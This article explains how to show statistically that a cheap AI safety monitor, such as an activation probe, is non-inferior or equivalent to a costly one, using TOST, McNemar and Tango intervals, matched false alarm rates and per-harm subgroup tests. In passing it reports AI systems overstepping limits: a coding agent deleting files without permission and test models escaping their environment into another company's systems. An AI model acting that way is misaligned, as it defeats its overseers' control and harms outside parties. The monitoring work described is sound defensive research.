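# Demonstrating that a cheaper AI safety check is as good as a costly one

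## What is claimed when a cheaper check is called as good as a costly one

An AI monitor, or check, is a system that reads the inputs, outputs or internal activity of another AI system and flags what looks harmful. The harm may come from a user who wants help with a cyberattack, or from the AI itself, as when a coding agent deletes files without permission. The developer's software may then block the response, pass the case to a stronger check or alert a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors in training, in testing and after release.

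Some AI safety checks cost almost nothing to run and others cost a great deal. A developer who pays for a check on every conversation has reason to replace a costly one with a cheap one, provided that the cheap one does the job about as well. Medicine has long dealt with a similar problem when a new drug is easier to take than the established one but may be slightly less effective, and someone has to decide what evidence would justify switching. The statistical methods developed for that decision apply fairly directly to AI monitors. The first step in using them, which is easy to skip, is to define "about as well."

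### The kinds of monitor and what they cost

Probes are among the cheapest checks. A language model handles text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on those activations to give a score for harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that a probe is cheap because it reuses activations the model has already computed, so no second language model has to process the full text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters on a large model from the company Reflection AI. With 64 people using the model at once, the probe cut the model's output speed by 0.6%. The probe was almost free, but that figure leaves out the price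 of the additional graphics processor on which it ran.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations. Developers often choose it because it is simple and needs little compute, according to *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), while more elaborate probes and specially trained models can detect more but need more compute.

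A prompted large model costs much more to run. The developer gives a second language model the transcript (the record of a session) and instructions on what counts as harmful, then asks for a verdict or a score. The second model has to read everything the first one read and wrote, which takes computing power and adds delay. Developers accept this because such monitors can be precise, and because more computation can improve them further. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that a weak monitor did better at watching a strong agent when given more computation per case.

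AI agents that conduct whole investigations cost still more, as do human reviewers. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives an example. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. The models left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments. METR investigated, spending roughly $400,000 on AI agents to go through this material, and still warned that the agents might have made errors that nobody had caught.

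In practice, developers stack these layers. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and then automated investigation and human response. In a cascade, a cheap check runs on everything and a costly one runs only on what the cheap one passes on. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both settled on cascades that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers.

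Even a stacked system takes considerable compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. The estimate covers a whole multistage system, from classifiers that score every token to automated investigators, rather than any single check, and OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company does not intend to bill customers for it, so OpenAI has a reason to reduce it.

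### Detection, misses and false alarms

To score a check, a tester needs transcripts that each have a reference label, the verdict the tester takes as true. The label may come from human reviewers or from a slow, careful labelling process that would be too expensive for everyday use. The tester then counts how often the check agrees with the label.

Most checks produce a score and flag every transcript whose score passes a threshold. The table gives invented counts for one check at two thresholds, on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless transcripts.

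| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 | 50 | 950 |
| Low | 96 | 4 | 150 | 850 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, and the miss rate is the share it fails to flag. At the high threshold these are 90% and 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of *harmless* cases that the check flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. At the low threshold the detection rate rises to 96%, and the false alarm rate triples to 15%. Each threshold sets both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and such a setting is called an operating point.

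Both rows describe the same check. The low threshold looks better if one reads only the detection rate, but it also produces more false alarms. Hall and Thompson ran into this trade-off when they tested AI auditors on records of agents misbehaving. The harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate that came with it. Alfano and colleagues, for example, report their detection rate at a threshold calibrated to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions.

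Even a 5% false alarm rate can be high. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a check with that rate will raise about 500 false alarms for every harmful transcript in the traffic, and a later system or a person will have to sort through them.

### Better, not much worse, or much the same

Someone who recommends a cheap check over a costly one could be making any of three claims.

The strongest claim is superiority, that the cheaper check is better. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) makes this claim based on what it calls preliminary experiments, in which probes outperformed much larger language models used as monitors. Alfano and colleagues also make it, reporting a detection rate of 93.1% for their probe and 72.7% for a prompted model.

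More often, the wording is softer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) concludes that its probes' performance is "comparable to that of prompted or finetuned medium-sized LLM monitors" (an LLM is a large language model), and that the probes use far less computation. "Comparable" could mean either of two quite different claims, for which medical statisticians have separate names.

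*Through the looking glass*, a 2011 review of these methods for medical researchers by Schumi and Wittes, distinguishes equivalence from non-inferiority. Two treatments are equivalent if they differ by less than some margin in either direction. The margin is needed because only an infinitely large trial could show that two treatments are exactly equal. A new treatment is non-inferior if it is not worse than the old one by the margin or more. It may be better by any amount.

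For monitors, the margin is the largest loss of performance the developer would accept, declared before the test. If the margin is five percentage points on the detection rate, a finding of equivalence means that the two checks' detection rates are within five points of each other, while a finding of non-inferiority means only that the cheap check's rate is less than five points below the costly check's.

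When the goal is to save money, the appropriate claim is non-inferiority. The developer is willing to give up a little detection to spend less, and nobody would reject the cheap check for catching *more* harmful transcripts at the same false alarm rate. In Schumi and Wittes's medical example, investigators developing a new treatment to prevent tuberculosis might sacrifice a small amount of benefit for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects, but they would be delighted if the new treatment worked better.

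Equivalence suits cases where a difference in either direction would be a problem. Drug companies use it to show that a generic medicine is biologically the same as the drug it copies. A monitoring team might need it if the check were meant to measure something, such as how often agents cheat on their tasks. If the cheap check flagged either more or less cheating than the costly one, the team could no longer compare its results with last year's figures.

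Non-inferiority is a weaker claim than "as good as" suggests. It allows the cheaper check to be worse, even demonstrably worse, as long as the loss stays within the margin. The saving has to be worth that loss, and no statistical test can show whether it is.

### Why "no significant difference" proves none of these

The most common shortcut is to test for a difference between the two checks, find no statistically significant one, and report that they perform alike. A hypothetical example shows why this is a mistake.

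A developer runs both checks on the same 100 harmful transcripts, with thresholds set to give equal false alarm rates. The costly check catches 90 and the cheap check catches 84. Both catch 81 of the transcripts, and both miss 7. The checks disagree on the other 12, which are called discordant cases. The costly check alone catches 9 of these, and the cheap check alone catches 3.

The usual test for paired results uses only the discordant cases. It gives the probability that a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 3 would occur by chance if neither check had a real advantage. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.15. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05, so the developer can truthfully write that there was no significant difference between the checks.

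But the cheap check caught six fewer transcripts out of 100, and with so few cases the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100, runs from a gain of less than one percentage point for the cheap check to a loss of nearly 13 points. If the costly check really misses 10% of harmful transcripts, a loss of 13 points would mean that the cheap one misses 23%, more than twice as many.

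This result supports none of the three claims. It does not show that the cheap check is better, since the cheap check caught fewer transcripts. It also does not show that the cheap check is non-inferior or equivalent, unless the developer had declared in advance that a loss of 13 points would be acceptable. The p-value shows only that 100 transcripts were too few to rule out luck. If the developer had used 200 transcripts and the results had split in the same proportions, p would have been about 0.02, and the developer would have had to report that the cheap check was significantly worse.

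This mistake has a long history in medicine. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. The trial therefore had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result even if the difference they considered worthwhile was real. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also cite a review of 71 trials that had found no significant difference. Only 30% of those trials were large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

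The shortcut also creates a bad incentive to run small tests. They rarely find a significant difference, so they suit a developer who hopes to find none.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the developer tests both checks on 10,000 harmful transcripts, and the costly check catches 300 that the cheap one misses, while the cheap check catches 200 that the costly one misses. The cheap check is significantly worse, with p far below 0.001. Yet the loss is almost certainly between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which should be acceptable to a developer with a margin of two points. Schumi and Wittes point out that a treatment can be both inferior and non-inferior in this way. A significant result shows only that there is some difference, but the decision to replace the costly check depends on how large that difference might be.

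To assess a claim that a cheap check performs comparably to a costly one, a reader needs to know which two checks the developer compared, at which operating points, and on what kinds of harm. The reader also needs to know what margin counts as comparable, whether the developer chose it before seeing the results, how many harmful cases there were, and whether the test could have revealed a difference if there was one. This last question is easy to forget, because even a large test can fail to reveal a difference. If every harmful transcript is so blatant that any check would catch it, a good check and a poor one will score the same, whether the set contains 100 transcripts or 10,000.

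## The two one-sided tests procedure and the non-inferiority test

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the two checks are equally good, so a test too small to detect a difference can make the cheap check look fine. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the cheap check is unacceptably worse. If the developer tests too few transcripts, that assumption stands and the costly check stays in use, so a small test no longer favors the cheap check.

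### The non-inferiority test

Let *d* be the true difference between the two detection rates, cheap check minus costly check, so that a negative *d* means the cheap check catches less. Let *m* be the margin. The test then weighs two hypotheses:

- The null hypothesis is that *d* ≤ −*m*: the cheap check's detection rate is lower by at least the margin.
- The alternative is that *d* > −*m*: the cheap check loses less than the margin, or nothing.

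Schumi and Wittes remark that this null hypothesis seems backwards, because it states that there is a large difference, whereas a null hypothesis normally states that there is none. The reversal puts the burden of proof on the replacement.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A developer runs both checks on the same 1,000 harmful transcripts, with these results:

| | Cheap check catches | Cheap check misses | Total |
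|---|---|---|---|
| Costly check catches | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Costly check misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The costly check's detection rate is 90% and the cheap check's is 88%, so the estimate of *d* is −2.0 percentage points. The developer also needs its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of 1,000 transcripts to another. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* gives the formula for paired yes-or-no results:

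standard error = √[(share of discordant cases − *d*²) / number of cases]

Here the standard error is √[(0.10 − 0.0004) / 1,000], or about 1.0 percentage point. If the developer had run each check on a separate set of 1,000 transcripts and found the same two detection rates, the standard error would have been 1.4 points. Using the same transcripts for both checks removes the variation from one set being harder than the other.

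Suppose the developer had declared a margin of 5 points. The estimate of −2.0 is 3.0 points above −5, which is three standard errors. A cheap check that was 5 points worse would do this well only about 0.13% of the time. This is below the usual 5% limit, so the developer could reject the null hypothesis and call the cheap check non-inferior.

With a margin of 3 points, the estimate is one standard error above the limit. A check that was 3 points worse would do at least this well about 16% of the time, so the developer cannot reject the null hypothesis and has not shown non-inferiority.

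### Adding a limit on the other side

To claim equivalence, the developer has to rule out a large gain as well as a large loss. This requires a second null hypothesis, *d* ≥ *m*, which states that the cheap check's detection rate is higher by at least the margin. The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, tests both nulls. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) set it out for comparing two versions of a drug. The developer may claim equivalence only after rejecting both nulls, and so concluding that *d* lies between −*m* and +*m*.

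In the example, the test against the upper limit passes easily, because the estimate of −2.0 is seven standard errors below +5 and five below +3. At a margin of 5, the developer can reject both null hypotheses and claim equivalence. At a margin of 3, the test against the lower limit fails, as before, so the developer cannot claim equivalence. This failure does not show that the checks differ by 3 points or more. Schuirmann notes that a further study of the same two products could still establish equivalence.

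The p-value for TOST is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, which is 0.0013 at a margin of 5 and 0.16 at a margin of 3. Schuirmann compares this with a procedure by the statisticians Hauck and Anderson, which uses the difference between the two p-values instead. In his hypothetical example, a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 has ruled out neither a large loss nor a large gain, but it passes under their procedure with a p-value of 0.04.

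### Why each test runs at the full 5%

Each of the two tests in TOST can use the full 5%, with no correction for multiple testing, because both have to succeed. That correction is for researchers who will claim success if *any* of several tests succeeds, because each extra test gives them another chance to be wrong.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and the cheap check is exactly 5 points worse. The developer will wrongly claim equivalence only if the test against the lower limit gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. The test against the upper limit will almost certainly succeed, and correctly, because the cheap check is far from 5 points better. Requiring both tests to succeed cannot add false claims. The same argument holds if the cheap check is 5 points better. The true difference cannot be at or beyond both limits at once, so the chance of a false claim never exceeds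 5%.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, distinguish it from the union-intersection method, in which each test must use a stricter significance level to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

When a study is imprecise, the chances of correctly and incorrectly claiming equivalence both fall well below 5%. With a standard error of 1.0 point, no result could establish equivalence at a margin of 1.5 points. Even if the two checks caught exactly the same number of transcripts, the estimated difference would be only 1.5 standard errors from each limit, and a one-sided test at 5% requires 1.645. Schuirmann thinks an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

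### Reading the result from a confidence interval

The developer can get the same result from a 90% confidence interval, which runs from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it and leaves 5% outside on each side. The test against the lower limit succeeds when the bottom of the interval is above −*m*, and the test against the upper limit succeeds when the top is below +*m*. TOST at 5% therefore succeeds exactly when the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*.

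In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −3.6 to −0.4 points, so the test shows equivalence with a margin of ±5 points but not ±3. Non-inferiority depends only on the lower end of the interval, so it also holds with a margin of 5 points but is not shown with a margin of 3.

A 5% equivalence test uses a 90% interval, rather than the 95% interval people often expect, because it applies the ordinary 5% standard to each side separately. The 90% level therefore doesn't relax the standard. This correspondence holds for the usual interval with equal tails, which is the kind used here, but not for every interval. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, warn against assuming that it holds in general, a misconception that they say has led to incorrect statistical practice.

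The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for public consultation, is stricter. It calls for a two-sided 95% interval even when only the lower end matters, so the chance of a false claim is 2.5%. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about −4.0 to just below zero, and both verdicts stay the same. But if the developer had declared a margin of 3.8 points, the cheap check would pass with the 90% interval and fail with the 95% one. A developer therefore has to fix both the error level and the margin in advance. The stricter level moves the lower end by only about a third of a point here, which seems a small sacrifice when a safeguard is at stake.

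### From generic drugs to language models

Schuirmann worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to decide whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original. He called the standard method at the time the power approach. The company tested for a difference between the drugs. If it found none, it estimated the study's power, the chance that it would have detected a difference large enough to matter. If the estimated power was at least 80%, the company could declare the drugs equivalent.

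Schuirmann showed that the power approach can penalise precision. A developer comparing two monitors might well think of this approach, because it sounds like a sensible repair to the "no significant difference" shortcut. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference between two drugs is 10. Under the power approach, the drugs count as equivalent when the standard error is 6 units but not when it is 2, because the difference of 10 is then statistically significant. TOST reverses both verdicts, so only the more precise study shows equivalence.

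The power approach also fails to keep the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. Schuirmann calculated that this chance could reach about 10% in a moderately sized study and that it approaches 20% as studies grow.

Regulators had commonly used limits of plus or minus 20%. Drug concentrations are easier to analyse on a logarithmic scale, where a fall to 80% is the same size as a rise to 125%, since 1/0.80 is 1.25. According to the FDA's 2001 *Guidance for Industry*, the agency recommended TOST in 1992, with a 90% interval for the ratio of the two averages and usual limits of 80 to 125%. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) keeps this rule, requiring the interval, after rounding, to lie between 80.00% and 125.00% inclusive. Because the whole interval has to fit, a generic whose estimated average is 81% of the original's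 would pass only in an extremely precise study.

Other fields took up the method slowly. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, introduced it to psychologists with a spreadsheet and free software. He had found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. One of his examples is a replication of a study in which exposure to organic food had made people's moral judgments harsher. The replication found no significant effect, and with TOST the replicators could also reject any effect of 0.384 points or more on a seven-point scale, a limit they had based on the original study's sample size.

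Almost a decade later, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) still describes equivalence testing as underused in the life and natural sciences.

The closest precedent in AI concerns language models that developers compress to make them cheaper to run. Developers often say that a compressed model performs like the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied TOST to such comparisons and audited 16 published claims of equivalence, none of which had a numerical margin set in advance. Singh says that readers therefore cannot check the claims against a standard the developers had set, but does not say that any of the claims is false.

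### Significantly worse and still equivalent

McNemar's test is the usual test for a difference between two paired detection rates, and the earlier example of 100 transcripts used it without naming it. *Biostatistics*, a guide to interpreting two-by-two tables, gives the test statistic as the squared difference between the two discordant counts, divided by their sum. For the 1,000 transcripts, this is (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0, with a p-value of about 0.046. The cheap check is therefore significantly worse, although the same data showed it to be equivalent at a margin of 5 points.

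These findings are compatible because the two tests reject different hypotheses. McNemar's test rejects *d* = 0, and TOST rejects every *d* of 5 points or more in either direction. So the cheap check is probably worse than the costly one, but by less than 5 points. With a margin of 3 points, the developer would find a significant difference and fail to show equivalence, which would be a good reason to keep the costly check.

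If the discordant cases had split 52 to 48, the 90% interval would have run from about −2.0 to +1.2, and the checks would have been equivalent at a margin of 3 with no significant difference between them. The earlier test on 100 transcripts showed neither a difference nor equivalence at a margin of 5, a result Lakens calls undetermined.

In the 1,000-transcript example, whether the result is significant depends on how the p-value is calculated. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation from the same 60 and 40 gives a p-value of about 0.057, which misses the 5% threshold. A developer could truthfully report either result. The decision depends on the estimated loss and its interval, which barely change.

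McNemar's test uses only the discordant cases, so a split of 60 to 40 gives the same p-value whether it comes from 1,000 harmful transcripts or 100,000. In the larger set, the cheap check's detection rate would be only 0.02 percentage points below the costly check's.

Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found 145 in which both had the same accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models got different items right. Two checks with equal detection rates may likewise miss different transcripts, so a developer should report how many transcripts each check caught that the other missed, as well as the difference in detection rates.

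### When the simple formula fails

The standard error used so far is an approximation that works well only when there are many discordant cases. Suppose a developer tests both checks on 50 harmful transcripts and both catch all 50. There are no discordant cases, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from zero to zero. The checks would then count as equivalent at any margin, however small, even though 50 transcripts are too few to rule out small differences.

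An interval published by the statistician Tango in 1998 avoids this. It takes each possible value of *d* in turn and asks how surprising the data would be if that value were true. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the formula:

*T* = (*b* − *c* − *nd*) / √[*n*(2*q* + *d*(1 − *d*))]

Here *n* is the number of transcripts, *b* is the number that only the cheap check caught, and *c* is the number that only the costly check caught. The estimated share of transcripts that only the costly check catches is *q*, which is recalculated for each *d*, assuming that *d* is the true value. The 95% interval contains every *d* for which *T* lies between −1.96 and 1.96, and the 90% interval uses −1.645 and 1.645.

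For the 50 transcripts, Tango's 95% interval runs from −7.1 to +7.1 points. Even the 90% interval, at ±5.1 points, is too wide to show equivalence at a margin of 5. In the earlier test on 100 transcripts, which had 12 discordant cases, the largest plausible loss is 12.7 points by the simple formula and 13.8 by Tango's method.

With 1,000 transcripts and 100 discordant cases, the simple formula and Tango's method give limits within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. The choice could still matter to a developer who had declared a margin of exactly 4 points and used the 95% interval. The cheaper check would pass with the simple formula, which puts the lower limit at −3.96, but fail with Tango's, which puts it at −4.01.

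Tango's interval is therefore the better choice when there are at most a few dozen discordant cases, and when the result is close to the margin. Because a computer does the calculation, the developer has little reason not to use the interval every time, provided they name the method before seeing the data. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* pairs the interval with a significance test by Nam, which uses the same formula and so always leads to the same conclusion.

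Both methods assume that the test cases are independent, so neither corrects for a test set full of near-copies. If a developer produced 1,000 harmful transcripts by writing 20 versions of each of 50 attacks, the results within each group of 20 will tend to be similar, and the confidence intervals from both methods will be too narrow.

### One side or both

When the cheap check has caught fewer transcripts than the costly one, as in the main example, TOST and the non-inferiority test always agree at the same error level, because the observed difference is closer to the lower equivalence limit than to the upper one. They can disagree only when the cheap check does better. Suppose the cheap check had caught 90 transcripts that the costly one missed, and the costly check had caught 30 that the cheap one missed. The cheap check would be ahead by 6.0 points, with a 90% interval from about 4.2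 to 7.8. It would be non-inferior at a margin of 5 points, but TOST would not show equivalence, because the gain might exceed 5 points. This does not matter to a developer who only wants to save money.

That developer could also claim superiority, since the whole interval is above zero. Schumi and Wittes explain that testing for non-inferiority first and then superiority, using the same interval, carries no statistical penalty. The EMA accepts this sequence if the investigators specified it in advance.

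A developer is most likely to need the two-sided claim for the volume of alarms. Suppose a team of reviewers can handle about 500 flagged transcripts a day, and the rest of the system is designed for roughly that number. If a new check flags 800, a backlog builds up. If it flags 200, the reviewers have spare time, but people who use the alarm count to spot a wave of attacks will think that one has ended. The developer should then apply TOST to the share of all traffic that each check flags, with a margin based on how many transcripts the reviewers can handle.

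Most replacements call for something between TOST and a single non-inferiority test, because the developer wants to show that the cheaper check's detection rate is not much lower and that its false alarm rate is not much higher. This takes two one-sided tests, one for each rate, each with its own margin. As in TOST, each test can run at the full error level because the developer will switch only if both succeed.

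### The verdict depends on the margin

One objection is that the developer can get either answer by choosing *m*. The same 1,000 transcripts show equivalence at 5 points but fail to show it at 3, and the data provide no basis for choosing between these margins. Schuirmann accepted that the limits have to come from outside the statistics, and left them to be set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics "(not by the statistician!)". The choice is harder for AI monitors because there is no settled practice to follow.

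Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, goes further and argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, not purely an inference, so the analysis should include the losses from each possible mistake. When he analyzed a simple trial this way, the result differed substantially from that of the usual significance tests. His argument has some force for monitors too. A developer who could put a cost on each missed attack and each hour of computing would do better to compare those costs directly than to compress them into one number. In practice, few developers can confidently price a missed attack, and outsiders would have no particular reason to accept their price.

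A more modest remedy is to report the confidence interval whatever the verdict, as EMA asks. Readers can then apply their own margin instead of the developer's. With an interval of −3.6 to −0.4, the evidence is enough to show that the cheap check is good enough for a reader who can tolerate a loss of 4 points, but not for one who can tolerate only 3. If the report also includes the four counts from the table, readers can recalculate the interval at whatever error level they prefer.

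The developer does not have this freedom. A developer who sees a lower end of −3.6 and then announces a margin of 4 has chosen the standard to fit the result. EMA's draft says that the formal conclusion should typically rest on the margin specified beforehand, not on the observed interval, and that meeting the margin does not automatically settle whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its risks. A monitor that passes at 5 points may still let through an additional 5% of the harmful transcripts compared with the one it replaces, and someone has to accept responsibility for those.

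## What to compare: the threshold, the kinds of harm and the whole system

A margin of 5 points is interpretable only if the developer says what the points measure. The same two checks can perform similarly or very differently depending on where the developer sets their thresholds and which harmful transcripts are in the test. The result can also change if the test covers the whole safeguard, including the traffic that a check never reads and the other checks that run beside it. A developer claiming non-inferiority therefore needs to specify the quantity measured, the population of cases and the system tested.

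### Detection at one false alarm rate

Comparisons of monitors often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold and lets testers compare checks whose scores run on different scales. The curve plots a check's detection rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that the check gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect check gives 1.

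Two checks can have the same area under the ROC curve and still differ greatly at the threshold a developer would use. Suppose a developer tests both checks on 10 harmful and 100 harmless transcripts, which makes 1,000 harmful-harmless pairs. The costly check scores 8 of the harmful transcripts above every harmless one but ranks each of the other 2 below 50 harmless ones, so it puts 100 pairs in the wrong order. The cheap check scores 5 harmful transcripts above every harmless one and ranks each of the other 5 below 20 harmless ones, so it also puts 100 pairs in the wrong order.

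| | Costly check | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 80% | 50% |
| Detection rate at 20% false alarms | 80% | 100% |

If a person has to look at every alarm, only the 1% row matters. On a million transcripts a day, a 20% false alarm rate means about 200,000 false alarms, and even a 1% rate means 10,000.

The area hides this difference because it gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and the range from 0 to 1% is only a hundredth of the graph's width. If two checks had identical curves outside that range, one could detect nothing within it and still have an area at most 0.01 lower. A developer who saw areas of 0.95 and 0.94 would probably call the checks comparable.

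This happens with real monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* bases its claim of comparable performance on the area under the curve, where the probes beat an 8-billion-parameter language model prompted to act as a monitor. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the prompted model detected more high-stakes cases than the probes. The best probe caught 43% of them at that rate, and the best language model caught 55%.

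A better method is to set each check's threshold so that both have the same false alarm rate on the same harmless transcripts, and then compare detection rates. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* does something similar, setting the threshold so that a monitor flags 5% of "innocent" runs, in which the agent does only its main task. Some prompted models return only a yes or a no, so each has just one false alarm rate. If the costly check works this way, the developer can measure its false alarm rate and set the cheap check's threshold to match.

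The right rate of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag blocks a paying customer's request, even 1% may be too high. If it only sends the transcript to a stronger check, the developer can accept many more false alarms. The high-stakes probes did much better at rates of 20 to 40%, which is why the researchers suggest using them as a first filter. The cheap check in the table would also be an excellent first filter if the developer could pay to send a fifth of all traffic to a better check.

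The developer also has to say which harmless transcripts the false alarm rate refers to. A check that flags 1% of ordinary conversations may flag far more of the conversations in which security professionals discuss real attacks. METR's innocent runs came from just six main tasks, so a threshold that gives 5% on those runs could give a different rate on other work. The rate is also less certain when it is estimated from fewer transcripts. If the developer sets the threshold so that 10 of 1,000 harmless transcripts exceed it, the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. Two checks set to the same nominal rate could then have true rates that differ by a factor of two or more, which would give the check with the higher rate an unfair advantage in detection.

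*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, tried a measure with hard cutoffs for false alarm rates but dropped it as too confusing, because it changed in jumps. A hard cutoff is awkward for someone tuning a probe, since a tiny change can make an acceptable probe unacceptable. The problem is smaller when a developer compares two finished checks, because the developer can adjust both thresholds until the false alarm rates match.

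### When an average hides a large loss

The Gemini researchers settled on a reasonable way to choose a threshold, a weighted average of nine error rates, some for false alarms and some for misses. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses, because real attacks are very rare and the researchers almost never want to flag an ordinary request.

A weighted average error is a poor way to decide whether one check can replace another, because it can hide a high miss rate on one kind of attack. The selected probe had an average error of 2.64% and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%, but the probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. When the researchers counted misses a fifth as heavily and reset the thresholds to match, the probe had a lower average error than Flash, even though it now missed 70% of those attacks.

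An ordinary detection rate has the same weakness, because it is also an average, taken over whatever kinds of harm the test set contains. In this invented example, a developer tests both checks on 1,000 harmful transcripts of three kinds, with equal false alarm rates:

| Kind of harm | Transcripts | Costly check catches | Cheap check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 600 | 540 (90%) | 555 (92.5%) |
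| Cyberattacks | 350 | 315 (90%) | 315 (90%) |
| Biological weapons | 50 | 45 (90%) | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 890 (89%) |

The overall loss is one percentage point. If the checks disagreed on 100 transcripts in all, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2.6 to +0.6 points, so the cheap check would be non-inferior at a margin of 5 points or even 3. Yet it misses 60% of the transcripts about biological weapons, while the costly check misses 10%.

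The one-point loss also depends on how many transcripts of each kind the developer collected. If each kind counted equally, the cheap check's average would be about 74%, a loss of 16 points from the same data. Neither average is the correct one. Weighting by the number of transcripts would suit a test set with the same mix of harms as real traffic, but developers rarely know that mix. Weighting each kind equally gives scams as a group the same importance as attempts to make a pathogen, which few people would accept.

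Averages are also less trustworthy when the harm comes from people trying to get past the check. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who don't switch to a disease the new drug treats badly, attackers change their methods. If they discover that the cheap check is weak on one kind of request, one language, or conversations that turn harmful gradually, they will send more of these. The mix in the test set then no longer matches the traffic, and the system's detection rate drifts toward the cheap check's rate on the kind of content it detects worst.

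The remedy is to decide before testing which kinds of harm matter and to require non-inferiority on each. Each test can use the full error level, as in TOST, but a good check can fail one of them by chance. If a check has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it will pass all five only 59% of the time. It is better to reduce this risk with more transcripts of each kind of harm, or a short list, than to go back to the average.

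The developer has to list the groups before looking at the results, because splitting the results in enough ways will almost always turn up a group in which the cheap check did badly by chance. A critic who wants to keep the costly check could use such a group to reject the cheap one, just as easily as a developer who wants to drop the costly check could report only the average to hide a real weakness. If the cheap check does surprisingly badly in a group that nobody listed, that is still a good reason to collect new transcripts of that kind and test again.

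### How much of the traffic each check reads

A detection rate describes only the transcripts that a check reads. If the developer can afford to run the costly check on only a random 20% of transcripts, and it detects 95% of the harmful ones it reads, it catches 0.20 × 95% = 19% of all harmful transcripts. A cheap check with an 80% detection rate catches 80% of them if it reads every transcript.

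If both checks were tested on the same set of harmful transcripts, the cheap check would score 15 percentage points lower, which would favor keeping the costly one. In use, the cheap check would catch more than four times as many harmful transcripts because it reads more of the traffic. The costly check would have to read about 84% of traffic to catch as many (0.84 × 95% ≈ 80%).

This comparison slightly overstates the cheap check's advantage, because reading five times as much traffic also raises more alarms. On a million transcripts a day, a 1% false alarm rate gives about 2,000 false alarms if the check reads a fifth of them and 10,000 if it reads them all. If the reviewers can handle only 2,000, the cheap check has to run at a false alarm rate of 0.2%, where its detection rate will be lower than 80%. It still catches more than the costly check if its detection rate at that stricter threshold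 is above 19%. The fair comparison is therefore between the two arrangements as the developer would run them, with the same total number of alarms.

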